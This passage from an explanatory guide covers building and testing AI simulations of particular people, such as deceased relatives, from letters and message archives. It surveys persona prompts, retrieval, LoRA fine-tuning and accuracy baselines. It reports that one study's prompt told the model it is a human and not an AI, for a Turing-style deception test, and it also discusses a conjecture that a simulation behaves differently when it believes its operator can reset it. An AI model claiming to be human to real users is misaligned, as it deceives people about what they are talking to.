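A simulation can also stay fixed or evolve. Morris and Brubaker's example of evolution is a simulation of a dead child that grows up. Nobody can check whether the resulting adult is accurate, because the child never reached adulthood. Milder changes are easier to defend. Adding a newly found box of letters makes the simulation more accurate, and adding news of a granddaughter's wedding gives it something new to respond to, but both still model the same person. That changes only when the simulation develops interests or opinions of its own.

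### Answering, guessing and declining

The records answer some questions, make an answer probable for others, and leave the rest open. Irene's diary shows how she felt about selling the lake cottage. If she praised four biographies of mapmakers, she would probably have enjoyed a fifth. If she never wrote about Daniel living abroad, we can't tell whether she would have minded.

A faithful simulation gives the person's recorded answer, as it stood at the cutoff date, when the records settle a question. If the records only make an answer probable, the simulation gives that answer with matching confidence. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about one in five should turn out to be wrong.

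The questions need careful sorting because one missing fact can reverse an answer. In *Is He Extroverted?*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from *Friends*, *Frasier* and *The Office* in which a character has to make a choice, and listed the unstated facts about the character that were most likely to decide it. They listed about 3.5 facts per question, but on average only 59% of one annotator's facts matched another's. For a real subject, a builder can list the facts each answer depends on and check whether the archive contains them. Because the annotators disagreed so much, a second person should make a separate list.

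On open questions, the simulation can guess, hedge or decline. The argument for guessing is that Irene herself would have answered. She had opinions about plenty of things she never wrote down, and someone who talks to a simulation for company doesn't want it to stick to what's on record. But the guess is likely to reflect what widowed surveyors in general would say, even if it is written in her voice. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 simulated respondents, each from the profile of one real person in the European Social Survey, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash correlated at 0.59 with the estimated average for people with the same profile, but at only 0.28 with the actual person's answers. Irene's letters are richer than a survey profile, but they are by definition little help on an open question.

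Hedging is more honest but can misrepresent the subject in another way. If Irene was blunt, a simulation that says "I suppose I might have minded" gets her voice wrong, even if the uncertainty is justified. The simulation should step out of character and hedge in the third person, for example by saying that she never wrote about Daniel living abroad, though she complained when her brother emigrated. Declining to answer is safest, but a simulation that declines too often becomes as uninformative as AI Mark.

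The choice should depend on how much harm a wrong guess could do. The simulation should decline open questions about the past, because an invented detail, such as a scarf or a regret, can become part of what a family remembers. It should also decline when someone will act on the answer, for example by selling a house. For tastes and reactions to new things, a mistake does little harm, so a guess is acceptable if the subject allowed it and the simulation labels it as a guess, as Irene's record requires for books. For most other questions, a third-person hedge is suitable.

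### Judging a simulation that runs for years

Suppose a simulation of a living man turns down an invitation that the man himself accepts. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, argues that over a long period this needn't count against it, because on another day he might have declined too. Over short periods, Brunet would compare the simulation with what the man actually did. Over long ones, the test is whether it has the right spread of possible responses, that is, the right probabilities

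P(response | history, context),

where history is what has happened to him and context is the present situation. Brunet's comparison is with climate, which scientists can still predict when they can no longer predict the weather on a given day. The best clone would have the "same climate, different weather".

People's answers vary from one occasion to the next. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed a survey that asked the same people the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. After subtracting the average answer to each question, they found that 38.8% of the remaining variance was noise that didn't persist between the two occasions. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini each question three times with the same profile, and the variance between runs was about 10% of the variance among real people. The surveys asked different questions, so this comparison is rough,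 but it suggests that the model varies less than a person does. A higher temperature would make the model's answers vary more, but not in the way the person's do.

One objection to Brunet's standard is that almost any answer could pass, since most people might say most things. Brunet answers this by scoring the probabilities with a proper scoring rule. A simple example is the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability of a yes and what happened (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Suppose the man accepted seven of ten similar invitations. A simulation certain that he would always accept scores 0.30, one that puts the chance at 50% scores 0.25, and one that puts it at 70% scores 0.21. The vague 50% answer therefore scores worse than the accurate 70% one. However, this example uses ten comparable occasions, and a dead man's letters may record only two.

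Brunet divides what others observe of a person into six parts: the machinery that produces speech and action, dispositions, memory, the way experience changes the person, the current context, and events with lasting consequences. If σₜ is the person's internal state at time t, cₜ the context and xₜ the events, the next state is drawn from

σₜ₊₁ ~ K(· | σₜ, cₜ, xₜ).

A builder can copy the person's state on a given day, but K, the rule for how the person changes, is much harder to recover. Brunet expects long acquaintance to expose a wrong K, and measures resemblance by how well judges can tell the simulation from the subject. If a is the share of correct guesses, the score is 1 − |2a − 1|, which is 1 when judges are right half the time and 0 when they are always right. The score depends on the judge, since a spouse will usually be harder to fool than a stranger.

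A man who breaks a promise has to live with the result, so he learns to promise carefully. Brunet suspects that a simulation of him will lack this caution if its operator can undo its mistakes by resetting it to a saved copy, and that people who know the man well will eventually notice. The conjecture assumes that the simulation has information about whether its operator can reset it, and that this affects its behaviour. It also assumes that events have lasting effects on goals or resources the simulation draws on, that judges can probe it over a long time, and that the signs of caution are hard to fake.

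Brunet once called this conjecture a theorem but has since withdrawn the word. Nobody has tested it. The proposed experiment would vary separately whether the simulation believes its operator can reset it and whether the operator actually does, and Brunet predicts that the simulation's caution will depend on the belief. Brunet also knows of no study in which judges talked to a simulation for weeks or months to see when they would detect it. The assumption about faking looks the weakest, because thirty years of letters already contain the man's caution, and a model with nothing to lose could copy it. Most griefbots have no resources or commitments that events could damage, so the conjecture doesn't yet apply to them. The case for judging a simulation by its spread of answers doesn't depend on the conjecture.

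### What each kind of record shows and hides

The records limit which versions of a person a builder can model. If the only records are interviews the subject gave at 80, a simulation of her at 30 will be mostly invented.

| Record | What it shows | What it hides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letters | Dated opinions, often with reasons, addressed to a known reader | Years when writer and reader lived together; everyday talk |
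| Private messages | Everyday wording, jokes and habits | Reasons; whatever people settled by phone or in person |
| Public writing | Positions the subject was willing to defend | Doubts and private views; an editor's changes |
| Recorded interviews | Speech, and answers to the builder's own questions | Earlier opinions, except as the subject remembers them; anything she wouldn't say on tape |
| Relatives' recollections | Behaviour that nobody wrote down | Family secrets; how the memories have changed since |

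A large message archive can contain less information than its size suggests. In the archive Wellyanto and colleagues used, half the conversations had five messages or fewer, and the dating apps exported only the lead author's side. He also spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography, which covers his values and beliefs directly, but as he saw them that day.

Relatives leave things out on purpose. A participant in *Remember You* (2026), a study of how people use deadbots, gave the AI her grandmother's warm memories, illnesses and some regrets from her youth. She withheld private matters, citing an old saying that "family shame should not be spread". The resulting simulation may be accurate in every detail and still be gentler than her grandmother was. Relatives' recollections are most useful for checking a simulation built from the subject's own words and for finding what those words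 omit.

### One man, two specifications

Frank Ashworth, another fictional example, was born in 1940 and left letters written from 1975 to 2005. He was a printer and a union man until 1990, when he lost his job, opened his own shop and began voting Conservative.

Frank's grandson wants to understand the miners' strike of 1984–85, so he specifies Frank as he was at the end of 1985, writing to Frank's brother Alec, a fellow union member, and saying what he said then. Frank's daughter Ruth wants the father she knew at the end of his life, so she specifies Frank in 2005, writing to her. Where Frank explicitly changed his mind, her version uses his later view instead of what he wrote earlier.

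| Question | Correct for Frank in 1985, to Alec | Correct for Frank in 2005, to Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Were the miners right to strike? | Yes. He sent £10 a month to the strike fund. | No. In 1997 he called the strike a mistake and regretted the money. |
| Who should run the railways? | Probably the state. He defends public ownership of coal and steel but never mentions rail. | Private companies, though he complained about the fares in 1999. |
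| Have your politics changed? | No. | Yes, after he lost his job. |
| Would you have voted to leave the EU in 2016? | He doesn't know what the EU is. | Open. He hated the paperwork but had good customers in France. A third-person hedge should report both. |

Without a specification, a simulation that searches all thirty years might retrieve the 1984 and 1997 letters together and reply that Frank had mixed feelings about the strike. A stranger would find that reasonable, but it is wrong under both specifications because Frank never had mixed feelings about the strike.

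Changing only the audience would change the answers again. After 1990, Frank's letters to Alec never mention politics, and the brothers stayed on good terms. A simulation of Frank writing to Alec in 2005 should change the subject when Alec brings up the miners, and a tester shouldn't mark that as a failure to answer.

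## Building the simulation from the person's records

Ruth has decided which version of her father, Frank, she wants to simulate, and she has thirty years of his letters in a box. To build the simulation, she has to turn the letters into clean text, set some aside for testing, and choose a persona prompt, retrieval, fine-tuning or some combination. Most of the research on that choice uses chat messages, which are shorter and far more numerous than letters, so only some of it applies to Frank's letters.

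### Preparing the archive

Letters need scanning, and someone has to check the dates by eye, because a misread year can put a letter on the wrong side of the cutoff. Messages are easier to collect. Wellyanto and colleagues collected messages from six platforms, mostly through each service's export feature or download page. They put dates and sender names into one format and deleted links, pictures and automatic notices.

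The next step is to pair each of the subject's replies with what came before it. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) merged messages that one person sent within two minutes of each other, and paired a message with a reply only if they were sent within five minutes of each other. *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) started a new conversation after any gap of more than six hours, and paired each reply with the conversation up to that point. A five-minute window would discard most replies from a man who answered his messages after work, so the builder should check the subject's reply habits before choosing a window.

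Both teams also removed repetitive messages, and Guo and colleagues removed bare acknowledgements. This improves the training material, but if the subject answered half his messages with "ok", a simulation built without those replies will be chattier than he was.

Then the builder has to remove other people's private information. Shi and colleagues used only messages from correspondents who had consented, and the people who supplied the messages ran the processing scripts themselves, so nobody else saw the raw text. Wellyanto and colleagues replaced each correspondent's name with a code and deleted the key. They warn that removing names can limit what the system recalls. Consistent labels such as "younger sister" should limit recall less, but they don't hide what the sister did, so somebody still has to read the archive and cut the most sensitive passages. When Wellyanto and colleagues did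 this, their lead author had to reread exchanges with former partners and with close friends who had since died.

Before writing any prompt, the builder sets aside part of the archive for held-out questions, which the subject answered but whose answers the simulation never gets. The builder should divide the archive by date, not at random. If a man told three friends about the same holiday, a random split may put one of those messages in the test and the other two in the simulation, which then only has to repeat them. Dividing by date avoids most of this. *PsyMemBehav* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) built profiles of social media users only from the users' activity before the dividing date. Retrieval could search only what the user had done before the moment the model was predicting. Any summaries and sample conversations should also use only material from before the dividing date.

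The latest letters, from 2004 and 2005, are also Ruth's best evidence of the Frank she wants to simulate. She can build a first version without them, test it on them, and then rebuild it with the same settings and all the letters.

### The persona prompt

Shi and colleagues' prompt is a good starting point. It contains the date, the subject's name, an instruction to reply in the subject's style, and one typical conversation of 15 to 38 messages, which the experimenters picked by hand. It ends with dated memories relevant to the current chat. It also includes a line telling the model that it is a human being and not an AI, which suits an experiment in deception but does not belong in a griefbot. Owen, building Irene's simulation, would replace that line with her cutoff date, her forbidden subjects and the rule that the simulation must label its guesses. Builders can also add interviews or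 survey answers if they have them.

More sample text doesn't always help. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried up to twenty excerpts per author and got the best imitations with five. Pasting in every letter might also make Ruth's simulation worse, even though modern models can take in hundreds of pages. In *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026), every model got worse at using personal details as the surrounding text grew longer. GPT-5.2's score, for example, fell from 66 to 49.

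*InterviewSim* (2026), however, found slightly fewer contradictions when models were given a long run of the person's earlier answers in date order than when they were given a hundred retrieved answers. It tested simulations of 100 people on interviews the models hadn't been given, and the difference was 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on which AI model judged the results. Date order may help because the model can tell which opinion came later. For a small archive like Frank's, Ruth could try both.

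### Retrieval

To prepare an archive for retrieval, software cuts it into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the user asks something, the software computes a vector q for the question and compares it with the vector d of each passage:

similarity = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖).

The result is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The software then adds the highest-scoring passages to the model's input. Guo and colleagues used the top five, leaving out near-duplicates and anything that scored below 0.35.

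Zhang and colleagues used BM25, an older method that counts shared words and gives rare words more weight. They found that five passages worked best, because fewer left out relevant history and more added noise. The number may matter less with other material. In *InterviewSim*, the simulation's answers scored 3.46 on a five-point scale for similarity to the real ones with ten relevant examples, 3.52 with a hundred, and 3.38 with a hundred random ones.

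*LUCid* (2026) tested questions where the useful information about a person came up in a conversation on another topic. Retrieval systems mostly failed to find it, and a better search setting won't fix this. If Ruth asks Frank's simulation about privatising the railways, the software will find his 1999 complaint about fares. It will probably miss the letter about losing his job, which doesn't mention trains but explains why his politics changed. A short summary of his life in the persona prompt would cover such cases.

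### Fine-tuning with small added matrices

A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices, and full fine-tuning changes them all. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves each original matrix W₀ as it was and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r is small. Training then adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and r = 8, this is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, about 0.4% as many. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) explains that freezing the original weights also helps the model keep its existing abilities.

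For each paired example, training adjusts A and B to raise

P(subject's actual reply | conversation so far).

The program goes through the examples a few times. Shi and colleagues used r = 8 and three to five passes, and Guo and colleagues used r = 4 and two passes. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning made the model much worse, and Shi and colleagues saw more random changes of topic with it. Training one simulation cost Shi and colleagues less than $5 in computing.

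Owen can't use this recipe as it stands, because each paired example contains the letter Irene was answering, and her record forbids using other people's letters for fine-tuning. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) introduces a method for novelists that avoids this problem by pairing each passage with a short description of its content. Owen could describe each paragraph of Irene's diary and train the model to turn the descriptions into her words. He would still have to cut any passages where she quotes someone else.

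### Twelve people and their acquaintances

Shi and colleagues built simulations of 12 people and tested them on 114 participants, each of whom knew the person being simulated at least slightly. Each chat lasted three minutes and began from a set topic, either general, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, or personal, such as a favourite holiday. The participant then decided whether they had talked to the real person or an AI, and gave a rating from 1 (definitely AI) to 7 (definitely human). There were more than a thousand chats, including 285 with the real people.

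| Who or what was chatting | Passed as the person | Rating on general topics | Rating on personal topics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompt and memory | 5% | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| o1, prompt and memory | 13% | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompt and memory | 25% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples, with memory | 25% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| The same, 4,000 examples, with memory | 35% | 2.8 | 4.1 |
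| The same, about 13,000 examples, no memory | 42% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, about 13,000 examples, simple retrieval | 41% | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| The same, about 13,000 examples, with memory | 44% | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| The real person | 71% | 4.4 | 5.1 |

Participants judged the real person to be human in 71% of chats and the best simulation to be human in 44%. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone could download, did much better than the strongest prompted model. The comparison isn't quite even, because the prompted models saw one sample conversation while the best Llama version trained on thousands of replies. But the methods also differ this way in practice, since fine-tuning can use far more of the archive to learn a style.

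The memory in the table has three levels. A language model summarises each conversation as a dated memory, then combines related memories into broader ones, and those into general themes, such as taking part in quiz competitions from 2018 to 2020. During a chat, a second program has access to all the themes throughout, picks those that seem relevant, and opens the more detailed memories beneath them. It passes on up to seven memories. Simple retrieval looked for the seven first-level memories most similar to the last four messages. Shi and colleagues developed the three levels because ordinary retrieval often returned outdated or disconnected memories.

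The three levels raised the pass rate by only two points over no memory, well within the margin of error. Memory seems to have helped on personal topics, where ratings rose from 3.5 to 4.2. Ratings fell from 3.5 to 3.2 on general topics, apparently because the model sometimes forced a remembered detail into a conversation where it didn't belong.

The prompted models failed mostly on tone. GPT-4o and o1 sounded polished and professional. Claude picked up a subject's abbreviations and slang, but a participant who knew the subject found "way too much enthusiasm" in a chat about skipping parties. The fine-tuned models got the tone right but changed topic or opinion without warning. Shi and colleagues think the training data caused this, since people's real messages often respond to something that just happened outside the chat.

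A simulation can pass this test without portraying the person accurately. One fine-tuned simulation was asked which class it had often skipped. It replied that the number of classes it had skipped was insane, and then that it hadn't skipped any. The participant rated it 7. Another simulation described owning a 4K camera and giving up photography. The participant gave it a 6 despite not remembering the subject being into photography. Participants have little time to follow up such doubts in three minutes.

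### One volunteer's ten years of messages

Guo and colleagues compared a volunteer's real answers with simulated ones. The volunteer contributed a private archive of 72,652 messages from about ten years. The researchers built five simulations on one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using LoRA alone, retrieval alone, a memory system called A-Mem alone, LoRA with retrieval, and LoRA with A-Mem. The volunteer and all five simulations answered 60 questions, half everyday chat and half about opinions and preferences. Judges saw the six answers to each question in random order and ranked them by how likely each was to be the volunteer's.

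Seven of the judges had been friends of the volunteer for at least three years, and they ranked the real answer first more often than any simulated one. Five other judges were strangers who had only a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and demographic details. The strangers preferred the simulated answers that used memory without fine-tuning to the real ones, by a margin far too large to be chance. A company that tests its griefbots on its own staff could therefore report excellent results for a simulation that the family would reject.

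The friends ranked the combined systems highest and retrieval or memory alone lowest. Retrieval with LoRA ranked above retrieval alone in 69% of comparisons and above LoRA alone in 61%. LoRA helped most in everyday chat, where the answers had to be short and casual. Retrieval and memory helped most with opinions. When asked whether they preferred big or small cities, the volunteer chose big ones for the people and the exposure. The reply from LoRA alone was that it was a tough one and both had their appeal, followed by "What about you?" The reply from LoRA with memory was that small cities were too slow, and the judges ranked it best of the simulations on that question.

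A specific answer can still be wrong. Two systems searched the same archive but gave different answers when asked about films. The one using retrieval alone answered that it liked action and fantasy, especially *The Lord of the Rings*, while the one using retrieval with LoRA answered science fiction, like *Interstellar*. Guo and colleagues present the second answer as combining the right style with grounded detail. The volunteer may like both films, but a builder would have to check the messages before trusting either answer.

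This study covers one person, and its judges read single answers, not whole conversations. Its main finding is that fine-tuning contributed most to how the simulation sounded, and stored memories to what it said about the person. Shi and colleagues found the same, which makes the result more credible.

### Whether this holds for newer models

Much stronger models are now available than those used in either study. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B were small even at release, and the prompted models that Shi and colleagues tested date from 2024. A much stronger model might imitate a style from a few samples, which would make fine-tuning unnecessary.

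So far, fine-tuning still seems to help. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, collected about a thousand messages from each of five people chatting with fictional AI characters. They trained a separate LoRA on Qwen3.5-35B for each person, then asked a judge to pick the real message from a pair. The judge picked the simulated message 56% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell the two apart. When the simulated messages came from a prompted DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge picked them 18% of the time, or 24% if the model had a written profile of the person. However, DeepSeek V4 Flash isn't the strongest model of 2026, and none of the five people's friends judged the messages.

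Zhang and colleagues did include stronger models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the behaviour of thousands of social media users and gave every model the same profiles and retrieved memories. Their model scored 59.7 for response quality, against 54.3 for GPT-5.4, and came first on 10 of the other 11 measures. This gap is much smaller than the one Zhu and colleagues found. The training also taught the model to imitate users in general, whereas a LoRA for Irene would learn only from her words.

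The old failures also persist. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), prompted GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 models played people asking an assistant for help. The models revealed 70 to 77% of what they wanted in the first message, compared with 56% for real people. Most of the fine-tuned simulators instead strayed from the task, with 19 to 51% of their messages doing nothing to advance it, compared with 7% for real people. *TRACER* (2026) calls the prompted models' style "too clean" because it lacks typos, fillers and unfinished sentences.

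Fine-tuning doesn't improve style on every model, though. In *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, Deng (2026) trained a separate LoRA on the stories of each of 50 authors. On Qwen3-4B, the LoRAs made each token of the author's unseen writing about 1.6 times as likely on average, while retrieval made almost no difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the same method produced practically no improvement. A builder should compare the model before and after training, and drop the LoRA if people who knew the subject don't notice an improvement.

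### How much material is enough

Shi and colleagues found that ratings rose with the number of training examples, though the gains shrank as more were added. With 500 examples, the small model was rated about as highly as prompted Claude. The larger training sets also went back up to ten years instead of two, so some of the improvement may come from covering more of the person's life.

Guo and colleagues tested the time span by adding one earlier year of messages at a time to the combined LoRA and memory system. Results improved up to about eight years of messages, then levelled off or fell slightly. This finding is weaker than the rest of their study because it relies on how many words and phrases the simulated replies share with the real ones, without any judges. The eight years are also the most recent ones, which suits a simulation of the volunteer today. Frank's grandson wants to simulate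 Frank as he was in 1985, so he would leave out the letters from the 1990s.

For published writers, the amount of text seems to matter less. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared imitations of well-known authors by AI models and trained writers. Expert readers strongly preferred the writers' imitations when the models had only a prompt. After GPT-4o was trained on an author's complete works, the readers judged its version closer to the author's style about 74% of the time. The amount an author had published made no clear difference, and the median cost was $81 per author. But even authors with only a few books have published far more text than most people leave behind, and the readers judged style, not whether the author would have agreed with the text.

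A bigger base model may not make up for a small archive. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trained LoRAs to rewrite AI-edited text in a user's style, and models from 0.5 to 7 billion weights scored almost the same. All of them were better at making the text sound natural than at recovering the user's style.

### Choosing a method

The archive sizes in this guide are rough because the studies used different people, languages and models. A builder whose archive falls between two rows should try both methods and let people who knew the person being simulated choose between the results.

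| Archive | Where to start | When to add more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few dozen letters or messages | Persona prompt with about five samples and a short life summary | Add retrieval if the letters are too long to include |
| Hundreds of letters, diaries or interview answers | Persona prompt and retrieval, with a date on every passage | Try LoRA on described passages if the tone stays wrong |
| 500 to a few thousand chat replies | Persona prompt and retrieval | Train a LoRA and keep it if acquaintances prefer it |
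| Many thousands of chat replies, with correspondents' consent | LoRA with retrieval | Use a three-level memory if the archive covers many years |
| Several published books | LoRA for style, retrieval for stated opinions | Add private letters if the simulation is for family |

A builder who can't get consent for fine-tuning, or who wants to use a model that customers can't fine-tune, can still improve the simulation's memory. For instance, *AI YOU Town* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) relies on prompting and refreshes the memory as the simulation is used.

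When a simulation goes wrong, the kind of error usually points to the method responsible.

| Sign | Likely source | First repair to try |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished, eager tone | Prompting alone | Choose plainer samples, then try LoRA |
| Sudden change of topic or opinion | Fine-tuning | Remove training replies that make no sense without outside events |
| An old job or opinion given as current | Retrieval | Add dates and exclude passages that the specification rules out |
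| Personal details forced into small talk | Retrieval or memory | Add fewer passages, and none when nothing is relevant |
| Details that appear nowhere in the records | Fine-tuning without retrieval | Add retrieval and tell the model to admit when it finds nothing |

Invented details are the hardest of these to notice, because they often come in the right voice. Deng tested for them using 50 fictional people whose chat histories another AI model had written. Some questions were about facts in the history, and others about things the person had never mentioned, such as a peanut allergy. The fine-tuned models identified missing facts as missing only 8.7% of the time. Telling them to say when something hadn't come up raised this to 53%. Retrieval with the same instruction reached 99%, but confirmed only 35% of the facts that were in the history.

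Owen can run the same check on Irene's simulation. He could ask it about twenty events from her diaries and twenty he has made up, then count how many real events it denies and how many made-up ones it confirms.

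## Testing whether it gives the person's answers

Asking Irene's simulation about forty events, half of them made up, tests what it has on record about her life. It doesn't show whether the simulation would answer a new question as she would, such as whether she trusts banks or would lend money to a nephew. Researchers have tested this on thousands of living people by comparing each person's answers with their simulation's. In some studies the simulations look almost as reliable as the people themselves, and in others they barely beat a guess based on the person's age and politics. Much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers scored the answers.

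### Setting up the test

Irene can prepare a test while she is alive. She answers 150 multiple-choice questions on matters her family might raise, then answers them again about a month later as a retest, without looking at her first answers. She leaves both sets with Owen. The builder never sees either set. After her death, Owen puts the same questions to the simulation, with the same options, and counts how often it picks her first answer. If the simulation replies in prose, someone who hasn't seen Irene's answers should match each reply to an option.

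On a numerical scale, a near miss deserves partial credit. The usual formula is

accuracy = 1 − |simulation's answer − subject's answer| / range of the scale.

If Irene answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulation answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Hiding the answers doesn't help if the records contain the same question in other words. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built simulations from interviews and tested them on a survey. They checked 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for duplicates and removed 27 survey questions, including one about whether the participant's mother had worked for at least a year. Removing these questions lowered the simulations' score from 72.4% to 69.4%. Owen should drop any test question that came up in Irene's recorded interviews.

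### What to compare the score with

If a simulation predicts that Irene would return a lost wallet, it is probably right, but the same prediction would be right for most people. Owen therefore needs baselines, which are scores from methods that use little or no information about her.

Random choice is the easiest baseline to beat, scoring 50% on yes-or-no questions and 20% on questions with five options. Always giving the most common answer among people in general usually scores much higher, although it uses no information about Irene. On a numerical scale, the equivalent is the average answer, or item mean. Owen can get the most common answers by taking some of his questions from a published survey. The demographics-only baseline gives the base model Irene's age, sex and politics but none of her papers, so comparing against it shows what the papers add.

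The retest shows how often Irene agrees with herself. People often treat that figure as the highest score a simulation could reach, but a simulation can beat it. Suppose that Irene says she would enjoy a cruise on 80% of the occasions when someone asks. Two of her answers will then agree with probability

0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

If a person says yes to a question 80% of the time, a simulation that always says yes will match her answer 80% of the time. Her answers match each other less often on a retest because both can vary, while the simulation's answer never does.

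Retest agreement also depends on the interval between tests. After two weeks, Irene may remember what she said, and after two years she may have changed her mind. On 108 of 131 survey questions, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent over two weeks than an earlier study had estimated from interviews two years apart. Retest agreement is a useful benchmark as long as researchers report the interval with it.

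### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours on their life and their views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The first version of the study, from 2024, used GPT-4o. The November 2026 version used Claude Opus 5.5, which was given material about each person and predicted their answers to 150 GSS questions.

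| Method | GSS answers predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 35% |
| Commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Opus 5.5 with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Opus 5.5 with the interview | 69.4% |
| Opus 5.5 with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, with demographics only | 62.2% |
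| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned, with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Dividing the score of the best Opus simulation by the retest gives

72.8 / 79.5 = 92%,

which makes the simulation sound nearly as good as the person. But always giving the commonest answer already scores 59.3 / 79.5, or 75%, by the same calculation. It is more informative to ask how much of the gap between the commonest answer and the retest the simulation closes:

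(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 / 20.2 = 67%.

The simulation closes about two thirds of the gap. Demographics alone close about 5%, and the fine-tuned model with the full material closes 79%.

The 85% that companies and researchers often quote for this study comes from the 2024 version. It is the same kind of ratio, the accuracy of the interview simulations divided by the participants' own consistency on the retest, so it doesn't mean that the simulations got 85% of the answers right.

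A builder can get most of the benefit from much less than the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points, which removed the person's own wording, gave 68.7%, which suggests that the facts in an interview matter far more than its style for predicting answers.

Adding interview and survey answers didn't improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much of $5 to give a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics only and 0.29 with interview and survey answers. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21 on average.

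Three members of the team co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, after they had designed the study and collected the data. The paper reports the baselines that make its results look less impressive.

### The same people in new studies

For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans roughly 500 questions over several weeks, covering personality, reasoning, money and demographics. They built a simulation of each person from most of the answers and tested it on the rest, which came from classic experiments on decision-making and a survey about prices. The simulations scored 71.7% for accuracy, compared with 81.7% for the participants themselves when retested and 59.2% for random answers.

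That comparison had no item-mean baseline, which predicts the average answer to each question for everybody. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the scoring and added one, the baseline was more accurate, scoring 75.6% against 72.7% for the simulations, which used hundreds of answers from each person.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy and sharing misinformation. They measured accuracy as before, and also measured the correlation across people between their answers and their simulations' answers for each outcome. This correlation is high when the people who gave higher answers than others had simulations that also gave higher answers than other simulations.

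| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved accuracy over demographics by 0.002, which could easily be chance. It did more for the correlation, but 0.20 is still weak. (The model that received nothing about the person scores above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

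The two measures can give different results because a simulation can rank people correctly and still get their answers wrong. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation given only their demographics might answer 3 for both, while one given the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both simulations are one point off on each answer, but only the second correctly shows who feels less in control.

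Peng and colleagues also describe five systematic distortions. First, the simulations were too alike: their answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Second, they relied on stereotypes. Their answers were closer to those of simulations given only demographics, at an average distance of 0.13 of the scale, than to the person's own, at 0.25. Third, they were less accurate for people with less education or income and for those with stronger political views. Fourth, their answers had an ideological slant, showing more trust in other people and in technology than the participants expressed. Fifth, they were too rational and well informed. In Toubia and colleagues' earlier test, the simulations were asked to estimate the number of African countries in the United Nations, and 98.8% gave the correct number, 54.

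A family might notice that last distortion first. A simulated grandfather who never gets a fact or a price wrong is less like the real one, though he may be a better source of information.

### The four parts of an answer

Ahn and colleagues explain these results by splitting each answer into four parts:

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise.

Suppose Irene, Petra and Daniel each rate how much they would enjoy three activities, from 0 to 10. The numbers in this table are invented, and each is one person's average rating for an activity over many occasions.

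| | A week's camping | An evening at the opera | A big family party | Person's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irene | 9 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Petra | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Daniel | 3 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Item mean | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The item mean for camping is 5. Irene's ratings average 6, one point above the overall average, so her person signal is +1, meaning that she gives slightly higher ratings in general. That still leaves 3 points of her rating for camping unexplained:

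9 = 5 + 1 + 3.

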